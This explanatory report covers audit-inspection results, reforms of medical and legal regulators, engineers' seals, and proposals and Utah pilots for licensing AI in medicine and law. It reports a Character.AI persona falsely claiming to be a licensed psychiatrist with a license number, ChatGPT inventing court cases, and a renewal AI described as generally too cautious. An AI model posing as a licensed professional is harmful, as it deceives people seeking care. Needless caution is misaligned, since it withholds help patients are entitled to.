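The PCAOB's main published measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms combined, the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It was still 26% in 2023 and fell to 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the recent figures for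 the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These rates do not describe a typical audit, because inspectors choose most audits because they are risky and only some at random. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to corrected accounts, though the Center represents audit firms and companies may have undiscovered errors.

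EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is skeptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the four largest firms' rate down to between 14% and 17%, not 8%. A firm can challenge a draft report before the board, then ask the SEC to review the result. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings at the firms' request. The reports on the four firms' 2024 inspections all had the same date, but the latest reports' dates span two months.

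Kramer admits that this is speculation, and other evidence counts against it. Bloomberg Government's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that preliminary results already showed fewer flaws in September 2025, months before the board's new members took office. The improvement also extended well beyond the firms with the most political influence. Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026) reports that the rate for all 143 inspected firms fell from 38% to 23%. Among American firms outside the global networks, it fell from 52% to 18% for those inspected every year and from 53% to 32% for the smaller ones.

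General leniency could also produce a broad fall, but inspectors were still finding plenty of faults elsewhere. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors also found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much. The law keeps firms' challenges to draft reports secret, and in October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman said the board was still working out what had caused the results.

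### The PCAOB at the end of 2026

Sarbanes-Oxley ended audit inspection's dependence on the profession's money but left it dependent on politicians. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC forced out the PCAOB's chair that July and has since replaced most of the other members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

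The PCAOB took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Some of the new leadership's plans would give firms' own judgments more weight. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to help decide which audits to examine. That could help inspectors find risky work, but firms might not flag the audits they least want inspected. In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Corso's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026).

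But the government has not abandoned enforcement against auditors. In March 2026 the SEC began hiring for its own group to pursue them, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer. The SEC can bring its cases in public, whereas the PCAOB must keep a disciplinary case confidential until it ends, which gives accused firms a reason to prolong it. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) describes how the PCAOB reorganized its enforcement staff in November into five specialized units, including one for the global networks.

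The PCAOB has survived its court challenges so far, though with less independence. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it continue but ruled that the SEC must be able to remove its members at will. A June 2026 ruling lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* (2026). If that ruling extends to the SEC, a president could control the PCAOB through the commissioners who appoint its members. Plotnick's *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (2026) reports that on September 30 a federal court in Washington ruled for the PCAOB in a case arising from its disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors. Three accountants based in Southeast Asia sued in November, claiming that the PCAOB had exceeded its powers by making them fly to Washington at their own expense, according to Perera's *Asia-Based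 Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (2026).

### Bristol and Shipman

Two scandals led to British doctors losing control of the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the register that Parliament created in 1858. The first concerned heart surgery on children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. An anaesthetist there, Stephen Bolsin, began warning colleagues in 1990 that too many babies were dying, but the operations continued until 1995. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies had died after open-heart surgery than would have died at a typical unit. As at Andersen, an expert had noticed the problem and his colleagues had not acted.

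The other scandal was the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, whom a jury convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry under the judge Janet Smith concluded that he had killed about 250. The GMC had let him off with a warning in 1976, after a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to feed a drug addiction. Among the first people to suspect him of the killings were a taxi driver and a local undertaker, who could see without medical training how many of his patients were dying. Smith's report of 2004 criticized the GMC for looking after doctors' interests too much and recommended ending the majority held by elected doctors.

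Since 2009 the UK's General Medical Council has had equal numbers of doctors and lay members, all appointed. A separate tribunal took over disciplinary hearings in 2012. Since late that year, doctors have also had to show every five years that they are still fit to practise. Lay people can judge whether a doctor lied or ignored complaints, but they still need evidence from surgeons to decide whether an operation was performed incompetently.

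Bristol's results improved before these changes. Paul Aylin and colleagues (2004) found that Bristol's death rate after open-heart surgery on babies under one fell from 29% in the early 1990s to 3% around 2000, while the national rate fell from 12% to 4%. Bristol had hired a new surgeon, and hospitals were comparing their results more closely. Doctors still controlled the GMC then, so lay control can't explain the improvement.

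No study has isolated the effect of the GMC's new membership on patient safety. The checks every five years might not have caught Shipman, because many of his patients liked him and he could have prepared a respectable file. Strict oversight can also harm doctors. The GMC's review found 28 cases of suicide or suspected suicide among doctors it was investigating between 2005 and 2013, though some were already ill.

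### Lawyers and the government

The Law Society, which represented solicitors in England and Wales, also regulated them and handled complaints from their clients. It handled the complaints so slowly that an official fined it £250,000 in 2006. The Legal Services Act 2007 required it to separate its regulatory work from its work for members. Solicitors now answer to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which answers to the Legal Services Board, where non-lawyers hold a majority. An independent ombudsman now handles complaints about poor service. The Act also allowed non-lawyers to own law firms.

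The new regulator has had serious failures of its own. In 2023 it shut down Axiom Ince, a fast-growing law firm, after more than £60 million of clients' money had gone missing. A review for the Legal Services Board concluded in 2024 that the regulator had not acted adequately or effectively. Studies have not established whether clients in England and Wales get better legal advice than they did before the Act.

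British Columbia, in Canada, has gone further. In 2019 Harry Cayton, who had run the British body that oversees health regulators, reported that the province's dental regulator paid too little attention to patient safety. The Health Professions and Occupations Act of 2022 replaced elections to health regulators' boards with government appointments, gave the public half the seats, and moved disciplinary decisions to independent panels. The government planned for the law to take effect in April 2026. Opponents challenged it in court, arguing that it gives ministers too much power over health workers.

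The province passed a similar law for lawyers in 2024. It puts lawyers, notaries and paralegals under one regulator. Lawyers would elect only 5 of its 17 directors, whereas they elect most of the Law Society of British Columbia's board. The Law Society and an association of trial lawyers sued, arguing that the constitution protects the legal profession's independence from government. In July 2024 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case went ahead.

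The lawyers' objection is self-interested, but it is stronger than the same objection would be from dentists. Lawyers sue governments and defend people the government prosecutes, and a client in such a case needs to know that the government cannot end her lawyer's career. A province could reduce lawyers' control without increasing its own by giving seats to members of the public who are not chosen by ministers.

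## What does a professional's signature certify when others, or an AI, did the work?

An engineer who seals a drawing certifies that she controlled the work and will answer for it, even if assistants drew every line. The seal is a sign of quality only if she checked the design. Either way, it identifies her as the person for a licensing board to hold responsible if the design fails. Professional bodies, courts and scientific journals apply much the same principle to work done by AI, although the person who signs may not be able to follow that work.

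### What an engineer must know before sealing a design

American engineers put a personal seal on their final plans and reports, and may lawfully do so only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. A model law for the states defines this as direct control and personal supervision, according to *Responsible Charge* (2017), a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers.

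States add their own details. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the engineer must have used her own judgment on every engineering matter in the design. In North Carolina, she needs full professional knowledge of the work and the authority to change or reject it at any stage. She must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). The people she supervises no longer have to be employees, according to the *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors. But she still may not seal work outside her direct control.

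A supervising engineer may seal a junior engineer's roof design if she agreed the loads with him, questioned his assumptions and checked his calculations as he worked. She may not seal a finished design that a friend brings from another firm, even if she reads it carefully and finds nothing wrong, because she does not know what the designer assumed about the site or which problems he noticed and ignored. In Missouri, an engineer who seals plans she neither prepared nor personally supervised commits a misdemeanor. Without such a rule, unlicensed designers could pay engineers to seal their plans.

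### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports 113 dead and 186 injured, while a later court decision puts the death toll at 114.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through both walkways, and each walkway rested on its own nuts. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hold the fourth-floor walkway and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from it.

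If two people hang by gripping the same rope, each person's grip supports one body, but if the lower person holds the upper one's legs instead, the upper person's grip has to support two. The change likewise doubled the load on the joints where the rods held up the fourth-floor walkway.

| Each fourth-floor joint | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Load it had to be designed for | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
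| Strength expected under the building code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Estimated average strength | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |
| Strength as a share of what the code implied | 60% | 27% |

The design load includes a dense crowd, and the expected strength includes a safety factor of 1.67. On the night of the collapse, the most heavily loaded joint was carrying about 21,400 pounds, of which 18,900 was the weight of the walkways. Investigators estimated the joint's strength at 18,200 pounds, with some uncertainty. The walkways had stood for about a year, although they could barely support their own weight.

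The original design, which used continuous rods, also broke the building code, but it would have survived that night. No joint would have carried more than about 12,000 pounds.

Several people could have prevented the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) describes who checked what. Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, ran the project and said he had expected Havens, the steel fabricator, to design the joints. Havens thought the drawings showed joints that the engineers had already designed. When a technician at the engineers' firm asked about the change from one rod to two, Duncan told him it was "basically the same". When an architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, Duncan assured him that it was. The court inferred that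 Duncan had never done the necessary calculations. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all put their review stamps on Havens's detailed drawings.

The engineers had another chance to check the design when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid their firm to review the whole lobby. Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

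Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licenses and the firm's certificate, and the appeals court upheld the decision. Gillum had sealed the critical drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had. He argued that he should not lose his license for Duncan's failures. The judges ruled that an engineer who seals a project cannot delegate responsibility for it, and they rejected the defense that engineers customarily let fabricators design such joints. The two men could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had disregarded their duty when they approved the design.

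The seal assigned responsibility well. Gillum could not blame Duncan, and neither could blame Havens. But it was harmful as evidence of quality, because it gave the owner and the architect a reason to stop worrying. The extra stamps on Havens's drawings added little, since nobody who stamped them had calculated whether the joint would hold. Without the collapse, a board would probably never have learned what the engineers had failed to do.

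### Engineers who never seal anything

Most American engineers in manufacturing never seal a drawing, and by the usual estimates only about one in five of all American engineers has a license. Many states exempt a manufacturer's employees from licensing when they work on its own products. Missouri's exemption seemed to cover the steel fabricator's staff at the Hyatt, which is one reason the court insisted that the project's engineers were responsible for the joints.

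Unlicensed engineers therefore design most cars and appliances, and many of these products are very safe. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Safer cars contributed to the fall, along with seat belt laws, better roads and less drunk driving. Manufacturers have to meet federal safety standards, recall dangerous models and compensate people injured by defective products.

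Manufacturers can also test what they make. A car company can crash dozens of prototypes before it sells a million cars, and accident reports will expose flaws that the tests missed. A hotel walkway is usually one of a kind, and nobody tests it to the breaking point before the hotel opens. The public has to rely on the engineer's calculations, so it makes sense to require that a qualified person do them.

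Liability and testing can fail as well. Two crashes of Boeing's federally certified 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In September 2018, a badly planned pipe replacement sent high-pressure gas into homes north of Boston, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. No licensed engineer had reviewed the plans, because Massachusetts exempted gas utilities from requiring such a review. Federal accident investigators urged the state to end the exemption, and it did that December. A licensed engineer might well have caught the mistake, but the Hyatt case shows that an engineer's seal does not guarantee that mistakes are caught.

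The comparison between cars and walkways shows that engineers can produce safe work without licenses if tests are informative and the manufacturer pays for failures. It does not show that licenses are useless for one-off structures. NSPE, the society of licensed engineers, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people who design or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. This would also increase demand for the license its members hold.

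### An engineer who used AI

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considered the case of an environmental engineer who used one AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and another to draw plans for changes to the site. She checked the report's key facts against journal articles but only glanced over the plans. Her client found that the plans had wrong dimensions and were missing safety features.

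The board accepted that the report was under her direction and control because she had reviewed it thoroughly, but it faulted her for uploading the client's private information without permission and omitting technical citations. The plans were a clear breach of responsible charge. The board compared the AI to an intern and said an engineer should question its suggestions and understand its results before accepting them.

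This is hard to reconcile with the society's definition of responsible charge, which excludes reviewing finished documents without having helped develop them. The engineer did supply the data and refine her prompts, but she could not know how the AI had reached its conclusions. The opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. According to its discussion, she should have disclosed the AI's contribution, but according to its conclusion, she had no duty to tell the client unless their contract required it.

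In 2025 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved AI guidelines under which the engineer is completely responsible for the work, however much of it the AI did. Engineers should also keep detailed records, including the AI's inputs and outputs. Those records would let a board check whether an engineer had controlled the work, which a seal alone cannot prove.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies similar duties to lawyers. A lawyer who uses generative AI must reasonably understand its limits and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. The opinion is more permissive than the engineers' rules in one respect. If a lawyer has compared an AI tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate, he may not have to read the rest. He is then vouching for the tool's past accuracy, since he has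 not checked each summary himself.

### Invented citations

Lawyers' signatures have often failed to ensure that work was checked, even where checking was easy. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

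The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases, mostly decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It had about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill AI (2026).

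The total has tripled in less than ten months, so well-publicized fines have not stopped people from citing invented cases. The increase does not prove that lawyers have become more careless, because more people are using AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. The database also includes people who represented themselves and had no license to lose.

Some judges have become much harsher. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59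 in fees and costs. The client suffered more than the lawyer, despite having even less chance of spotting the false cases.

*Three Strikes and You're Out* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that another New York lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. This is close to an engineer lending out his seal. The judge imposed a financial penalty on the lawyer and his client and referred the lawyer to the court's grievance committee.

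Lawyers still need to check the output of specialized AI tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading AI tools for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist. Lawyers already promise roughly that when they sign a brief, but a specific promise just before filing may still help, as some honesty oaths did in experiments.

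### Why an AI cannot be an author

Several scientific papers listed ChatGPT as an author in late 2022 and early 2023, and leading journals soon banned this. In May 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, said that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and are responsible for what it produced.

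A human author's name does not prove that she checked the work either. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 Covid patients, which reported more deaths among those who took the drug hydroxychloroquine. The data came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder was one of the four authors. After other scientists noticed implausible numbers, the company refused to give independent reviewers the full data. The other three authors could not vouch for the data and retracted the paper within two weeks. *The Lancet* has since required more than one author to have seen and verified the data, which brings authorship closer to responsible charge.

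### Signing work that the signer cannot follow

Lawyers can look up a citation and authors can ask for the data, but an AI might produce a design or an argument that nobody can follow. Suppose it produces 1,000 designs, of which 50 have a serious flaw. An engineer who catches 90% of the flawed designs and rejects no good ones will sign 955, of which five, or about 0.5%, will be flawed. If she catches only 10%, about 4.5% of the designs she signs will be flawed, slightly less than the 5% that were flawed before her review.

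Even experts may catch fewer AI mistakes than they expect. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%. The radiologists knew how to read these images, so an engineer reviewing a design she could not follow would presumably do worse.

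By the ethics board's standard, a professional should not seal a design she does not understand. That would keep the seal meaningful but prevent her from using a better design that no human can understand. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a client can see her seal but can't tell whether she understood the design.

Making her liable could still help the client. Suppose each flawed design would cost her $1 million. If 5% are flawed and she cannot tell which, each signature costs her an average of $50,000. That gives her a strong reason to measure how often the AI is wrong, or to refuse to sign. If she signs for a fee of $2,000, either she believes that fewer than one design in 500 is flawed, or she doesn't expect to pay the full damages, perhaps because the flaw might stay hidden until she has retired or the damages might be far more than she owns.

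When a professional has little control over the work she signs, her signature only gives people someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The professional takes the blame for an automated system she had little control over, while the company that built it may escape blame.

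Mathematicians have found one way to rely on work that is too long to check by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof depended on enormous computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but could not check everything. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof so that a computer program could verify every step, and finished in 2014. People still had to trust the checking program and confirm that the statement it verified was Kepler's conjecture, but those tasks were small enough for a person to do.

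Most engineering and scientific work has no such checker. If an AI forecasts how a contaminant will spread through groundwater over fifty years, an engineer who cannot follow its reasoning can honestly certify only what she has checked, such as where the data came from and how often the AI's earlier forecasts were right.

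## Are AI systems being licensed for professional work?

By late November 2026, no AI system appeared to hold a license to practise medicine or law in the United States or England. Utah lets several companies use AI to renew or write prescriptions, but only by temporarily not enforcing some of its licensing laws against them. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales has authorized a law firm that provides its services through AI, and human solicitors are responsible for what the firm does. Some medical researchers want AI systems themselves to be licensed.

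### How an AI would earn a medical license

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as judging whether a spot on a lung scan looks dangerous. A general language model fits this system badly because it can also suggest a diagnosis, help choose an antibiotic dose and answer a patient's questions. One company may build the model, a second adapt it and a third add features, so nobody is clearly responsible for the result.

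*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes licensing AI systems much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, lists the steps. The AI would take a test for each skill and then work under supervision in an approved health system, as a new doctor does in a residency. Its license would specify which tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much supervision. Hospitals could restrict the AI further or switch it off. The AI would take updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke its license.

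Liability would depend on how independently the AI worked. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for riskier tasks, and the developer would be liable for lower-risk tasks that the AI did with more autonomy. A doctor would then be less likely to take the blame for a system she could not control, and a developer with an unreliable system would have a reason to keep it supervised.

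*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) makes a similar proposal with a specific pass mark. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and meet the same standard on any relevant specialty exam. Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. After the exams, the AI would treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. It would then get a license for that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone. The license would last a year or two before renewal.

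The teams seem to differ on what they would license. The 2025 proposal would give the developer a license for the base model, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025). Bergman wants regulators to look at each deployment, because that is where patients face the risk. His approach seems safer, since a model that does well in a city hospital may fail in a clinic with no specialist to call, but it would take much more work. If 500 clinics adopted the same model and each had to review 250 cases, clinicians would review 125,000 cases in total.

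### Would such a license mean much?

Patients of doctors with higher exam scores are slightly less likely to die, but those doctors had also spent years examining people. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, but a real patient may leave out the most important one. To test whether this matters, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked them to work out what might be wrong. When language models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. Newer models may ask better questions, but a written exam would not test that.

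The supervised trial is meant to answer this objection. Bergman also wants hospitals to measure results on their own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning. This software was supposed to alert hospitals to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its vendor reported good performance, but University of Michigan researchers found in 2021 that it missed two thirds of cases.

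A limited scope of practice is harder to enforce on a general model than on a person. A nurse practitioner knows that she may not perform surgery, but a general model will attempt almost any question unless its developer blocks it. Blocking works best when the permitted task is narrow. Developers can fairly easily build software that can prescribe only eight acne creams, but nobody could write such a simple rule for "primary care".

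If a developer changes a model a month after its annual test, the new version could treat patients for eleven months before being tested. A board could demand a full test after every change, but then a developer that found a dangerous fault might have to delay the fix. A reasonable compromise would be to run small automatic tests after minor changes and full tests after major ones, although somebody would have to decide which changes were major.

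That decision requires technical staff, which most licensing boards lack. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the 2025 proposal a clever thought experiment. Their editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the main obstacles as regulators' limited expertise and the difficulty of defining who is responsible. Both teams reply that the job needs new federal capacity. Bergman and his coauthors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. Compulsory fees could pay for engineers without letting developers choose their own reviewers, the way audit firms once did.

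An opinion piece summarized in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* proposes leaving professional AI unlicensed and instead putting duties on the organizations that develop and deploy it. They would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm.

### Who holds permission now

| Case | Legal status | Who holds the permission | Who is liable |
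|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's medical pilots | Temporary relief from some licensing rules | Each company, for one product | The company, and possibly its doctors |
| Healthy Technology Act | A bill in Congress | Nobody | The bill's definition of a prescriber leaves this open |
| Pennsylvania's chatbot suit | Alleged unlicensed practice | Nobody | The state wants a court to hold the company responsible |
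| Garfield.Law | Authorization of a law firm | Garfield.Law Ltd | The firm, while named solicitors answer to the regulator |

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A Utah patient who has run out of blood pressure pills can ask an AI made by the company Doctronic to renew her prescription. She proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The AI checks her prescription records and asks about side effects, other drugs and whether the pills still work. If it finds no problem, it can authorize another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

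The permission comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division promises not to punish the company for unlicensed practice as long as it follows the agreed procedures. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the office or the company can end it at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that these agreements do not license AI companies to practise a profession. Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)

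Doctronic is responsible for running the system and must cover the state's losses if someone sues over it. Patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and companies in the program must either carry insurance against the AI's mistakes or set aside their own money to cover them.

Each renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician. The office's page says that the licensing standards for these clinicians are "untouched", but under the signed agreement, the division will not enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. A patient might still sue a doctor who put his name to a renewal he never saw, but the division has promised not to discipline him just for that. An engineer who sealed a drawing she had never seen could lose her license.

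### What can 250 reviewed renewals show?

Under the original plan, a physician had to approve the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription went to a pharmacy. Physicians would review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they were sent, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%. In a similar pilot by Legion Health, for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, the AI must agree with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

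These reviews can expose a bad system but will probably miss a rare, dangerous mistake. Suppose the AI makes one such mistake in every 2,000 renewals. There is an 88% chance that the first 250 cases contain none, and a 54% chance that all 1,250 contain none. If the AI then handled 100,000 renewals a year, it would make about 50 dangerous mistakes, and a 10% sample would include about five of them. Reviewers may also agree too readily when they see the AI's answer first, as radiologists did in an experiment with suggestions presented as an AI's.

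Early results from Doctronic's pilot in Utah are reassuring but limited. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic's analysis put the risk in cases of disagreement at minor to moderate or lower. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, and the state had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that the AI was generally too cautious. An independent evaluation had just begun.

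Before the pilot, Doctronic tested its AI in a study of 500 urgent-care visits, with its chief executive among the authors. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still safe. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that credited Utah with meaningful safeguards but criticized the limited pre-launch evidence.

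Utah has since tightened the agreement. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions before physicians stop checking that group in advance. This makes sense, because 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills are little evidence of how well the AI handles blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a habit-forming sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Doctronic had promised to focus on drugs with low abuse potential and established safety profiles, so the first review of the list was probably too lenient.

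Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. In late November, the office's page still described any extension as up to the office.

### The doctors object

The state's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, eleven of the board's fourteen members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision, since a patient may otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still checking every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

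The board's members, mostly doctors, belong to professions that could lose work to a cheap AI, as North Carolina's dentists lost work to teeth whiteners. But unlike the dentists, they could not shut down the competition themselves, and they warned of a specific danger to patients. The removal of the two drugs suggests closer medical review was useful.

The state now discusses proposals with a working group from the board. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health met the board before starting its acne pilot in October 2026, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Nolla's AI goes further than Doctronic's, because it scores a patient's acne from a face scan and writes a new prescription. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicine about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for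 a typical visit to a dermatologist. The head of the American Medical Association said that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own, and doubted that it could meet the standards required of humans.

Bergman argues that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of doctors. If a doctor must check every case, the number of doctors still limits how many patients the system can treat. Pilot programs like Utah's will therefore face pressure to reduce supervision, even where the evidence for doing so is weak.

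### A chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. A state investigator had told "Emilie", a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, that he felt sad and empty. The chatbot offered to schedule an assessment, said it could prescribe medication and gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026). The state asked for a court order to stop the company's bots from posing as licensed professionals.

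The state relies on a law that forbids "any person" to practise medicine or offer to do so without a license. Software is not a person in the ordinary sense, so the suit treats the company as the unlicensed practitioner. It is harder to decide whether a role-playing character is offering medical care. An actor who plays a doctor is not offering care, but his audience doesn't usually ask him for treatment. The problem extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five websites claimed to have Pennsylvania medical licenses when journalists prompted them.

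### An AI law firm in England

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. An AI assistant provides the whole service, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The company holds the authorization, as any other law firm would. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that named solicitors remain accountable for the work, and Irish Legal News adds that regulated firms must carry a minimum level of insurance.

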